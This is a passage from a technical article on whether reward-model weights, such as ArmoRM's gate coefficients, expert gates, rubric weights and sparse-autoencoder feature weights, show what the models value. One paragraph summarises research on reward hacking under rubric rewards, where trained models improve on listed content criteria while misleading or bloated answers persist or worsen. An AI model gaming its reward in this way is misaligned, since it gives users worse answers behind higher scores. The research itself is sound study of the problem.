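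Effective weights can also be negative, so Paruolo and colleagues object to treating them as shares of variance. For a reward model, the sign is useful because a negative value means the head usually gives the higher score to the response that loses overall.

### Twenty experts without names

Researchers also use gate weights to describe experts, the heads that a model learns from preference pairs alone. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) described each expert by the prompts on which it had the highest gate weight. This description shows which prompts the model uses the expert for, but not which responses the expert scores higher. In broad categories such as academic questions, the most accurate expert for a prompt often did not have the highest gate weight.

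Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, therefore compared three ways of choosing the examples that describe an expert. They built reward models with 20 experts on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, and trained a gate to set the experts' weights from the prompt. They used two collections of preference pairs, one a large general mixture called 700K and the other taken from Reddit. For every expert, they ranked the pairs by one of these quantities:

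- the expert's gate weight;
- the size of the difference between its scores for the two responses;
- the size of its contribution difference, which multiplies the gate weight by the score difference.

A language model then read the ten highest-ranked pairs and summarised what they had in common. Ranking by gate weight produced descriptions of topics, such as requests for baking advice. Ranking by score difference produced descriptions of responses, such as a preference for detail, and many of these were nearly the same. Ranking by contribution difference often produced descriptions of both topic and response. On legal questions, for instance, one expert gave higher scores to answers that cited statutes and suggested practical steps.

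Wang, Mu and colleagues measured how often the expert and the full model scored the same response higher, to test whether the chosen pairs represented the expert's role in the model. They also counted how often removing the expert changed the model's decision. Their figures average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 10% of pairs for each expert. The table shows their results for all three rankings on the same Reddit model.

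| Pairs chosen by | Expert and full model agree | Removing the expert changes the decision | They agree, but removal changes nothing | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 69.6% | 64.2% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 78.1% | 64.9% |
| Contribution difference | 93.4% | 7.9% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Wang, Mu and colleagues concluded that contribution differences are the most informative basis for describing experts. Five annotators looked at the top ten pairs for five experts per method and rated, from 1 to 5, how coherent the pairs were and how well the description fitted them. Contribution differences received the highest ratings on both. However, the study was small, and an expert's top pairs can be coherent even if the expert did not decide those comparisons.

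The descriptions also generalised to new examples somewhat better than those from the earlier method, which used gate weights and a model trained for that purpose. On Reddit, the correlation between an expert's contribution differences and a language model's judgement of which response fitted the description was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the earlier method. On 700K, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.26. These correlations are modest, which means the one-line descriptions leave out much of what the experts do.

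### What agreement and removal measure

Choosing pairs where an expert's contribution difference is large almost automatically raises its measured agreement with the full model. The overall lead is the sum of all the experts' contribution differences, so the larger one expert's difference is, the more likely the sum is to have the same sign. This would be true even of an expert with random scores. Suppose the combined contribution difference of the other experts follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, independently of this expert. If this expert's own difference is close to zero, it will agree with the full model half the time. If the difference has size $s$, it will agree 84% of the time, and at $2s$, 98% of the time.

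The removal test is stricter, and it shows no advantage for contribution differences. Removing the objectives they picked out changed slightly fewer decisions than removing those picked out by gate weights, but all three figures are so close that their order may not be meaningful.

Removing an expert can change a decision only if that expert agreed with the full model. An expert that favoured the loser reduced the winner's lead, so removing it increases the lead. Subtracting the removal figures from the agreement figures therefore gives the share of pairs in which the expert agreed but the other experts would have made the same choice without it. Choosing the expert by contribution difference raises this share, shown in the fourth column of the table, from 69.6% to 85.5%, so the whole gain in agreement comes from pairs that the expert did not decide.

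A large contribution from an objective doesn't reliably show that it decided a comparison, because large contributions often occur in pairs with a clear winner. If an objective contributes 0.30 to a lead of 0.50, the same response would still win by 0.20 without it. If it contributes 0.03 to a lead of 0.02, the other response would win without it. To find the pairs that an objective decided, a developer can look for those where its contribution divided by the lead, $C_i/D$, is above 1, whatever the size of $C_i$.

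Training also had a large effect on the results. Wang, Mu and colleagues added penalties that encouraged each comparison to depend on only a few experts. They applied these penalties to contribution differences in the model behind the table, and to gate weights or score differences in other models.

| Penalties applied to | Pairs chosen by | Agreement | Removal changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
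| Gate weights | gate weight | 57.6% | 1.3% |
| Gate weights | contribution difference | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Score differences | score difference | 62.2% | 2.6% |
| Score differences | contribution difference | 61.7% | 0.1% |
| Contribution differences | contribution difference | 93.4% | 7.9% |

In the other two models, the pairs chosen by contribution difference had even lower removal figures than the alternatives. The 93.4% agreement therefore depends on both training a model for this purpose and choosing examples the right way.

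The effect of removal also depends on the number of experts. With 10 experts, removal changed 0.06% of decisions in the contribution-trained model, compared with 11.1% in the earlier model with pairs chosen by gate weight. With 5 experts, the figures were 6.6% and 26.7%. Wang, Mu and colleagues suggest that a small contribution-trained model may rely mainly on one expert.

Without any penalties, the experts learned nearly identical scores. Agreement was 99.8%, and removing an expert changed only 0.02% of decisions. Wang, Mu and colleagues note that high agreement alone does not make experts interpretable. Their result also shows that a removal test reveals little about collinear heads, because the remaining heads produce nearly the same scores as the one removed.

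They acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that an expert corresponds to a clean or meaningful preference, and that it may miss patterns that are weak or absent in the training data. All of their measures are indirect, since nobody knows the true structure behind people's preferences. They therefore do not claim that a description is complete or the only correct one.

ArmoRM's heads have names and were trained on ratings, so these results apply to it only by inference. The algebra still holds because ArmoRM's overall score is also a weighted sum, but the percentages don't carry over, since they depend on the training penalties, the number of experts and how similar the experts are. ArmoRM was trained without comparable penalties to keep its heads distinct, so removing a single head may rarely change a decision.

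### Gate weights and attention weights inside language models

Many language models also use gates. Some of their layers contain dozens of small subnetworks, called experts, and the gate activates a few of them for each token (a piece of text). These experts do not score responses. Developers who want a smaller model often remove the experts with low average gate weights or low activity, assuming that these matter least.

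Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption on three language models. They ranked experts by four summary measures, including how often the gate activates an expert and its average gate weight when active. In five layers of each model, they chose 200 tokens per measure. For each token, they removed the highest-ranked active expert, then the lowest-ranked one, and compared how much each removal worsened the prediction of the next token. Removing the highest-ranked expert did not do reliably more damage in any of the 60 combinations of measure, layer and model.

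Engmann and colleagues also tested the gate weight for the particular token, which is a closer analogue of a coefficient for a particular prompt and might succeed where an average over many tokens fails. Only one of 15 tests, in the last layer of a model called OLMoE, gave a positive result after correction for multiple testing. The effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations of the paired differences. It is also doubtful, because a rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues had dismissed a similar effect elsewhere because the rank test did not support it.

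In two of the models, experts with higher gate weights changed their layer's output more, but that change often had little effect on the final prediction because the other experts compensated. In the tested early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a token's eight active experts hardly affected the average prediction. Similarly, a reward model's coefficient can indicate the size of a head's contribution without reliably indicating whether the head was needed.

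The audit covers only three models, all with many interchangeable experts, and its confidence intervals are wide. It is also only an analogy for ArmoRM, where a researcher can calculate the effect of removing a head by subtraction. In a language model, later layers transform an expert's output in complicated ways, so a researcher has to run the model again to learn the effect of removing the expert.

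The same issue came up several years earlier in a dispute about attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each part of its input. Researchers often displayed these weights as explanations of the model's output. Engmann and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not Explanation*, which found that the weights did not predict what happened when someone altered the corresponding inputs. Other researchers disputed its conclusion, partly because they disagreed about what an explanation has to do. A coefficient in ArmoRM has a more definite role than an attention weight because it multiplies one named score in a sum, but it is still only one of the two factors in each product.

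### Removing a head from ArmoRM

Running a removal test on ArmoRM takes no retraining, only the head scores and gate weights for a set of response pairs. The verbosity correction complicates it, however, because each head brings its own penalty $\lambda_i$ into the sum. If $d_v$ is the difference between the two responses' verbosity scores, the head and its penalty together contribute

$$g_i\,(d_i - \lambda_i\, d_v).$$

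Suppose the winner leads by 0.10 on helpfulness and 0.25 on verbosity, and the helpfulness head has a gate weight of 0.3 and a verbosity penalty of 0.4. The helpfulness coefficient times the difference in head scores is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030. With the penalty included, helpfulness contributes 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 0. Setting only the helpfulness coefficient to zero would lower the winner's overall lead by 0.030, because the penalty would remain in the verbosity coefficient. Setting the gate weight to zero before applying the penalty would leave the lead unchanged. The second method better shows whether helpfulness decided the comparison, since the penalty exists only because the helpfulness head is in the sum. The released model stores the penalties, so a tester can calculate both versions.

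Similar heads should be removed together as well as one at a time. If ArmoRM's five UltraFeedback heads each add 0.006 to the winner's lead and the remaining heads subtract a total of 0.010, the lead is 0.020. Removing any one UltraFeedback head leaves a lead of 0.014, which might suggest that none of them matters, but removing all five changes the lead to −0.010 and reverses the result.

The tester also needs a baseline, because almost any change can reverse a very close comparison. One option is to shuffle a head's score differences among pairs from similar prompts, instead of removing them, and count the decisions that change. If shuffling changes many decisions, the head may just have a large spread. If removing the differences changes about as many decisions as shuffling them, the changes from removal are weak evidence that the head's scores fit the particular responses.

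Anyone who runs ArmoRM on the three published answers to the synonym question can check whether removing the code-complexity head changes their order.

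## Can the coefficients be made readable?

ArmoRM's coefficients are hard to read because they were trained only to predict preferences and because many of the model's heads overlap. One remedy is to drop the gate and use the same coefficients for every prompt. Another is to keep a gate but train the model so that its heads have distinct functions. Researchers have tried both, and both have drawbacks.

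### One set of weights for every prompt

The reply in icdt's thread recommended fixed weights from Wang, Dong and colleagues, who trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, one built on Llama 3 70B and one on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. Each model predicts five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Training minimises only the squared error of these predictions, so coefficients are needed only to combine the ratings into a single score. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes that step as an optional weighted sum. NVIDIA's page for the 340B model and the model card *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM* each recommend particular weights for it.

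The table gives the weights, with each one's share of the total (ignoring signs) in brackets.

| Attribute | 340B model | 70B model | 70B model, when used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 (13%) | 0.65 (23%) | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 (32%) | 0.80 (28%) | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 (20%) | 0.45 (16%) | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 (20%) | 0.55 (19%) | not used |
| Verbosity | −0.33 (14%) | −0.40 (14%) | not used |

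These weights are easy to inspect because they show the model's trade-offs directly. In the 340B model, two extra points of complexity add 0.94 to the overall score, enough to offset a loss of about 1.3 points of correctness. The annotation guidelines define complexity by vocabulary and sentence structure, from language a child could follow (0) to expert language (4). A developer can therefore look at the weights and object that expert vocabulary can make up for factual errors in the overall score. Nobody could make such a general objection to ArmoRM without first collecting its coefficients on many prompts.

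Fixed weights also make scores comparable across prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one prompt may be no better than a 2 on another. Their models predict ratings on a fixed scale and combine them in the same way each time, so a higher score should mean a better response even when the prompts differ.

The drawback of fixed weights is that the trade-offs can't change with the prompt. The model rewards complexity equally in an explanation for a physicist and one for a six-year-old. The heads do see the prompt, so a response can get a lower helpfulness rating for being too difficult, but the complexity coefficient still counteracts that. Replacing ArmoRM's gate with fixed weights lowered its RewardBench score by about four points. The 340B model scored 92.0 with fixed weights, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM on the same average, but it is more than 40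 times as large, so the comparison is weak evidence about the gate's effect.

### A value or a fit?

Wang, Dong and colleagues found the five weights through "a search for optimal weights" on RewardBench. They say that the three-attribute version, which they used to train language models, was best at separating chosen from rejected RewardBench responses. The weights are therefore fitted to that benchmark's labels.

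A fitted weight depends partly on things that have nothing to do with values. If the correctness head made more random errors, the search would probably give it less weight, even though nobody cared any less about correctness. The weights also depend on the benchmark's composition, since the overall figure is an average of four categories and a different mix could favour different weights.

The difference between the two models looks like such an effect. Both learned from the same ratings, yet helpfulness has 41% as much weight as correctness in the 340B model and 81% as much in the 70B model. Annotators' ratings on these attributes correlate at 0.94, so the search had little basis for choosing one split over another. If score differences on the two heads have equal variance, correlate at 0.94 and follow a normal distribution, the two models' weights on this pair of attributes would order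 about 98% of response pairs the same way. The combined share of helpfulness and correctness is more stable, at 45% and 51%. Using fixed weights removes variation between prompts, but not the instability that comes from collinear heads.

The positive weight on complexity may also be a statistical correction. Complexity ratings correlate only weakly with helpfulness, which is little reason to make complexity a fifth of the total. A positive weight on complexity and a negative one on verbosity could together favour responses that say a lot in few words. Wang, Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

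The 92.0 is somewhat optimistic because the weights were chosen on the same benchmark used to report accuracy. The effect is probably small, since there are only five weights and 2,985 test items. The greater risk comes from reusing fitted weights as a training signal. The three-attribute sum was used to score responses, and a language model trained on those scores learns to make the same trade-offs. The developer has then adopted the weights as a policy and ought to be able to defend them, wherever they came from.

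A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), avoided choosing weights by training a model only on helpfulness ratings. This model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes. It did better in every category except Chat Hard, where it scored 1.3 points lower. The overall difference of 0.6 is too small to show that one objective is better than five, but there is no sign here that the other four improve the ranking.

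If only helpfulness is used, its single coefficient of 1 is easy to read, but the annotators have done the weighing instead. HelpSteer2's guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so each annotator had already traded correctness against clarity and length before choosing a number, and the coefficient doesn't show how.

### Weights written into a rubric

Since 2025, many developers have trained language models with rubrics, which are checklists for judging a response to a particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes the criteria. Each criterion gets a weight and a category: essential, important, optional or pitfall. A judge, usually another language model, checks the response against each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula,

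$$R(x,y)=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is negative for behaviour that the response should avoid. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Rubric weights can adapt to the prompt and still be readable, because a person or a language model wrote them for a stated reason. A rubric for a question about synonyms, for example, would be unlikely to include code complexity. However, this approach requires a new rubric for every prompt and a separate judgement for every criterion, whereas ArmoRM scores a response to any prompt in one pass. If a language model wrote the weights, they reflect that model's view of what matters, which the developer still has to check.

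Some declared weights are also partly fitted. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives each dimension of its rubric a fixed weight between 0 and 3. Its developers used an ablation study to choose these weights separately for each type of data. For example, all harmless tasks share the same weight on tool use, but other types of task can have a different one. This is a compromise between using one set of weights for everything and using a gate to set them for each prompt. A reader can see how *RUBAS* trades safety against usefulness on each type of task, but its developers may not have chosen that trade-off on principle.

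Even a weight chosen on principle can mislead, because a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. In an invented rubric, one critical criterion is worth 5 points and five minor ones are worth 2 each. A response that meets the critical criterion and one minor one scores 7/15, or 0.47. A response that meets only the five minor ones scores 10/15, or 0.67, so it wins despite failing the criterion with the largest weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore studies alternatives in which a group of criteria earns credit only if the response meets all of them. *RUBAS* gives some criteria a similar veto, so that breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. With either kind of veto, the weights alone don't describe how the score works.

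*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a more systematic gap between weight and influence. The rubrics it analysed put most of their weight on things a response should contain, such as facts or disclaimers, and little on faults to avoid. Required facts are easy to list, but it is hard to list every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. Training brought large gains on the first kind of criterion, while results on the second stayed flat or got worse. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) responds by asking the judge to raise the weights on faults, so that the penalty for a fault is at least as large as what the response could gain by adding more of the content that the fault criterion covers.

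The sign of a weight can be hard to read too. In *MetaRubric* (2026), all weights are non-negative, and a separate reference value of 0 or 1 determines how each criterion counts. If the reference value is 0, a response earns the weight by meeting the criterion, but if it is 1, the response loses the weight by failing the criterion and earns nothing by meeting it. So when two criteria both have a weight of 3, one can be a reward and the other a penalty. *MetaRubric* also examines whether a judge still gives credit when a response no longer contains the required evidence, which is like checking whether a reward model's head measures the objective it is named after.

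### Penalties that push experts apart

Fixed weights and rubrics both start from named criteria. Researchers have mostly tried the other remedy on experts, which are named only after training. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues tested whether the model's architecture or its training makes experts hard to interpret. They changed the training loss and kept the architecture and data the same.

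As in their work on contribution differences, the reward model has a gate and $K$ linear experts on top of a frozen backbone. If $g_k$ is the gate weight of expert $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is its score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, the basic loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\,\sigma(\Delta_k).$$

ArmoRM adds up the weighted score differences, then converts the total into a probability. Here each expert makes its own prediction, and the gate averages the predictions. Training therefore credits or penalizes each expert for its own prediction on a comparison, which somewhat encourages the experts to differ.

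Wang, Mu and colleagues added three penalties. The first discourages the gate from spreading its weight over many experts on a single prompt:

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{H(g(x))}{\log K}\right],\qquad H(g)=-\sum_k g_k\log g_k .$$

$H$ is the entropy of the gate weights. Dividing it by $\log K$ gives a scale from 0, when one expert has all the weight, to 1, when all experts have the same weight. For a question about electrons in an atomic shell, a trained gate gave one expert a weight of 0.967 and divided the rest among the other four, so the normalised entropy was about 0.10.

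The gate could satisfy this penalty by using the same expert for every prompt. The second penalty prevents that by rewarding high entropy in $\bar g$, the average of the gate weights over a batch of prompts:

$$L_{\text{balance}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}\left[\frac{H(\bar g)}{\log K}\right].$$

The third penalises experts whose score differences rise and fall together:

$$L_{\text{diverse}}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2 .$$

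Training minimises $L_{\text{pref}}$ plus a multiple of each penalty, by default 0.5 for sparsity, 0.5 for balance and 2 for diversity.

### Recovering categories that training did not name

Wang, Mu and colleagues first tested the penalties on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit posts and replies. They sorted its forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) but did not give the model these labels. After training five experts, they named each one after the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where its gate weight was highest.

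They then took each expert's top 50 test prompts and measured purity, the share that belonged to the expert's category. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert named for that category would reach about 41% purity even if its top prompts were random. They also measured specialisation, which is an expert's accuracy on its own category minus the average accuracy of all experts on that category. The table gives averages over three training runs. It includes MiCRo (Shen and colleagues, 2025), a model of the same kind whose training encourages the gate to spread its weight evenly.

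| Model | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no experts | 70.7% | | | | |
| Experts, ordinary training | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.594 | 60.8% | −0.43 |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 50.3% | 0.24 |
| Experts, all three penalties | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.010 | 84.8% | 5.56 |

With ordinary training, the gate gave all five experts almost exactly the same weight on every prompt, so there was almost nothing to interpret in its weights. With the penalties, the gate usually selected one expert, and that expert tended to be better than the others on its own category. But the penalties also lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which cancelled the whole advantage of having experts over a single score.

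The same pattern appeared on 700K, the large mixture of preference pairs, but with a smaller loss of accuracy. With 20 experts, the penalties lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 83.8% and raised specialisation from 0.09 to 15.13. With a newer backbone of 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 82.6% with or without the penalties. On LMArena, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, accuracy was 64.6% for a single score, 61.1% for ordinary experts and 60.2% for experts with penalties, so using experts lowered accuracy more than adding the penalties did.

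### Why a sparse gate is not enough

The ablation experiments show what happens when a developer uses only some of the penalties. These figures come from single runs on SHP, so small differences between them mean little.

| Penalties (sparsity, balance, diversity) | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average weights | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.00 |
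| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 54.8% | −0.57 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.77 |
| 1, 0.5, 2 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 92.0% | 1.35 |

The third row is the most instructive for anyone who reads gate weights, because it shows how weights that look ideal can mean almost nothing. The gate put nearly all its weight on one expert per prompt and used all five about equally, but the experts were nearly interchangeable, and purity was close to the 41% expected of random prompts.

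The last row has the highest purity in the table, but the gate relied on one expert for nearly every prompt, so a reader who saw only the purity figure would pick the wrong model. Doubling one penalty was enough to make the gate rely on one expert, so a developer has to tune the penalties carefully. Wang, Mu and colleagues recommend starting from settings that worked on other data.

Experts' names can be misleading even in the model that worked. In one run on SHP, the expert named after fiction was also the most accurate of the five on academic questions, at 69.5%. On those questions, the gate gave it 24% of the weight and gave 36% to an expert named after academic questions, which was only 65.8% accurate. On 700K, a language model wrote a description of each expert from its top prompts, and another judged which test prompts fitted the description. Those judgements correlated with the gate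 weights at 0.38 on average. For an expert described as giving technical advice on software, the correlation was −0.19, so the gate tended to use it less on prompts that fitted its description. Several other experts had overlapping roles. For example, the gate weights of two of the experts for harmful requests correlated at 0.96. The diversity penalty applies to the experts' scores, so it doesn't stop the gate from using two experts on the same prompts.

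These names, like others based on gate weights, describe the prompt, for example "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". The names of ArmoRM's heads are at least meant to describe the response.

### Turning an expert up

Wang, Mu and colleagues also tested whether changing a gate weight changes preferences as one would expect from the expert's name. They used Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which each pair of responses comes with two attributes that favour opposite responses. For example, one response may be clearer and the other more creative. During training, each prompt included a description of the attribute that mattered. For the test, they removed the description and adjusted the gate by hand.

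For each attribute, the researchers chose the expert whose top 100 prompts most often carried that attribute. They took the pairs that the model got wrong without this expert, set the expert's gate weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and measured the share of pairs the model now got right. This share rose steadily with the weight and passed 60% at a weight of 1. On average, the model with all three penalties beat the best alternative by 4.2 points.

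At full weight, the chosen expert alone decides which response is preferred. An expert that picked responses at random would correct half of the wrong pairs, so correcting a little over 60% is a modest result. But guessing would also spoil half of the pairs the model had got right, and Wang, Mu and colleagues report that few of those changed for the worse. They also found that raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert changed many preferences, though choosing the expert by attribute worked better. Part of the effect therefore comes from the experts differing at all, and part from their names being roughly right.

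This is better evidence than a plausible label, because an intervention could have shown the label was wrong. But the test covered only experts trained on prompts that spelled out the attribute, and nobody has run it on ArmoRM's named heads.

### Fifty examples, and a gate that barely moved

The comparison that includes ArmoRM tests whether a model can adapt to a new preference. Wang, Mu and colleagues chose seven RPR attributes, such as humour and factual accuracy. For each one, they froze the experts and used 50 example pairs to update the gate with Hedge, an algorithm that shifts weight towards experts that did well on the examples. The models in this test had not been trained on RPR. The comparison also included other adjustable models.

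| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | +0.63 |
| HyRe (20 reward models with adjustable weights) | 43.5% | 49.5% | +5.98 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | +9.35 |
| Experts, ordinary training | 43.9% | 53.5% | +9.57 |
| SARM (sparse features) | 48.8% | 64.1% | +15.33 |
| Experts, all three penalties | 46.3% | 72.1% | +25.81 |

All the models start below 50% because many of the attributes favour a response that people would not usually prefer. On the humour pairs, ArmoRM chose the funnier response only 14% of the time, before and after the update. Its accuracy rose by 3.0 points on user friendliness and 1.4 on creativity, and did not change on the other five attributes.

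Wang, Mu and colleagues do not explain ArmoRM's result. The simplest explanation, that ArmoRM has no head for humour or storytelling, is a poor one by itself. ArmoRM does have heads for correctness, truthfulness and honesty, yet its accuracy on the factual-accuracy pairs stayed at 81.7%. There was room to improve, since ordinary experts gained 7.5 points on those pairs and reached 89.2%. The experts that adapted best were not named for these attributes either; their descriptions mention mathematics problems, summaries and requests for advice.

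Overlap between the heads is more convincing, especially together with ArmoRM's non-negative gate weights. Let $d_i'$ be the difference between two responses on head $i$, after the verbosity correction. The gate weights sum to 1, so the difference in overall score is an average of these values:

$$\min_i d_i' \;\le\; \sum_i g_i\,d_i' \;\le\; \max_i d_i' .$$

If all 19 corrected heads score the more serious response higher, it gets the higher overall score however the gate is set. Adapting to humour requires at least one head that scores the funnier response higher, which is rare when all the heads track general quality. The diversity penalty makes such disagreement between experts much more common, so the gate's weights can change which response scores higher overall.

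The update may also have been too weak for ArmoRM. Fifty examples make two batches of up to 32, so ten passes give only about 20 updates. With ArmoRM's gating temperature of 10, doubling one head's weight relative to another takes a change of $10\ln 2\approx 6.9$ in the gate's raw outputs, compared with 0.69 at a temperature of 1. ArmoRM's head scores also lie close together, which may make good and bad heads hard for the algorithm to tell apart unless it rescales the scores. But the gate did move a little in another test, on simulated users from the PersonalLLM dataset, where ArmoRM gained 1.2 points while MiCRo and the ordinary experts lost accuracy.

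A developer could tell these explanations apart without training anything large. They could first count the RPR pairs on which all 19 corrected heads favour the wrong response, since no gate can fix those. They could then search directly for the non-negative weights that get the most of the 50 examples right and try them on the test pairs. If accuracy stays near 43%, the heads are limiting it. If it rises to 60% or 70%, the update rule is the problem and the published comparison underrates ArmoRM. Until someone does this, the 0.63 is weak evidence about named objectives in general, because ArmoRM also differs from the other models in backbone, training data and loss.

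The comparison between the two sets of experts is much cleaner because only the penalties differ, but how much the penalties help depends on the data. With training on LMArena, ordinary experts reached 78.7% after adaptation, experts with penalties reached 79.2%, and HyRe reached 80.0%. A model can evidently adapt well without experts that a person could describe.

It is also easy to read too much into adapted weights. After adaptation to factual accuracy, the expert for summarising or extracting information from a text gained the most weight, which makes sense. After adaptation to innovativeness, an expert for questions with a false or absurd premise gained the most. Wang, Mu and colleagues consider such links plausible, but a reader could probably explain many other experts in the same way.

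### Thousands of features with fixed weights

Sparse autoencoders combine the two remedies by separating a model's features and then giving each one a fixed weight. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will stand for a single concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to build a reward model called SARM.

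They trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. For the version with 8 billion parameters, that gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. They then froze the autoencoder, discarded the language model's later layers, and trained the earlier layers and one weight per feature on preference pairs. If $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, the score is

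$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x,y).$$

GPT-4o named the features afterwards by reading texts that activated them. One feature, with a weight of 0.0008, responds to calculations and programming. Another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy.

SARM uses the same weights for every prompt, but it can still treat prompts differently because different features become active. A developer can lower the weight of one feature without affecting responses in which it is inactive. Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features and report that scores shifted as expected on the target data and hardly at all elsewhere. Unlike ArmoRM's gate weights, SARM's weights can be negative, so it can penalise a feature directly.

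Zhang and colleagues criticise models like ArmoRM because they require expensive ratings and leave each head unexplained. A helpfulness head may have a clear name, but nobody can see which properties of a response raised its score. SARM addresses this, but it produces a much longer list of features. The features' names are guesses made after training, and some features activate too rarely to be named. As with ArmoRM's coefficients, a large weight does not show that a feature decided a comparison.

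SARM's accuracy is in dispute. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms conventional reward models on RewardBench 2. Wang, Mu and colleagues found that it reached 75.7% on 700K, compared with 83.5% for a single score. The two groups used different training data and tests, and each group reported better results for its own method.

In the same comparison, WIMHF (*What's In My Human Feedback?*), a method by Movva and colleagues that also uses a sparse autoencoder, reached 60.4%. WIMHF is meant to describe what a preference dataset rewards, so low accuracy as a reward model matters less for it than for SARM. Wang, Mu and colleagues suggest that both methods lose accuracy because they learn features separately from the preference task, and many of those features have little to do with preferences.

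One advantage of SARM's features, for a reader who wants to know what a model values, is that many of their descriptions concern the response, such as "provides an incorrect, irrelevant, or hallucinated response to the prompt". Such a description is closer to an objective than a description of the prompts on which the gate uses an expert.

### Could the penalties fix ArmoRM?

Adding the sparsity and balance penalties to ArmoRM's gate would be easy, since the gate takes only minutes to retrain. The diversity penalty would have no effect, because it depends on the head scores, which are fixed once the backbone and heads are frozen. The result would probably resemble the third row of the ablation table. The gate would give a large coefficient to one head from each group of collinear heads, selected more or less arbitrarily. A demonstration might then show a coefficient of 0.9 on honesty for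 some prompt, which might be no more meaningful than 0.199 on code complexity, even though it would look far more so.

The diversity penalty would work only if a developer retrained the heads, and it would then conflict with training them to match the ratings. For example, two heads that accurately predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings must correlate as strongly as the ratings do. Forcing that correlation towards zero would make at least one head worse at predicting the quality it is named after. This conflict doesn't arise for experts, which have no ratings to match.

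## What can be learned from the overall score alone?

If the coefficients are hard to interpret and repair, a user could ignore them and look only at the overall score. This is one reading of icdt's suggestion, and there is a good case for it.

### Why the score is enough for many tasks

Best-of-N sampling, data filtering and reinforcement learning of a policy (the language model that writes the responses) use only the overall score, so the coefficients affect them only through that score. The code that Wang and colleagues provide for everyday use of ArmoRM returns only this score.

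The overall score also has the most evidence behind it, since preference benchmarks test its ranking of responses and not the coefficients.

Researchers at Princeton University have used ArmoRM's overall score in place of human judgement. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), they trained language models with various reward models and needed to measure how much the responses improved. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated ArmoRM's score as the true quality of a response. Their results did not depend on whether the coefficients could be interpreted.

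The overall score is enough to choose among responses to the same prompt, as long as it ranks them well. Comparing scores across prompts is riskier.

### Scores for different prompts

Since the Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, a developer could add any function of the prompt to the score,

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)+h(x),$$

without changing the loss. An ordinary reward model could give every answer to a cooking question 3 points more than every answer to a legal question and still fit its training data equally well.

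ArmoRM's heads predict ratings on a fixed scale, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a response gets 0.8 on all 19 heads. Its overall score is 0.8 × (1 − s), where s is the sum of the verbosity penalties, each multiplied by its head's gate weight. If s is 0.1 for one prompt and 0.3 for another, the same ratings produce scores of 0.72 and 0.56.

A single overall score means little by itself. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit. An answer about wrapping things in aluminium foil scored 0.079, and one comparing baseball with cricket scored 0.140. The second answer may be better, or answers to its question may tend to score higher.

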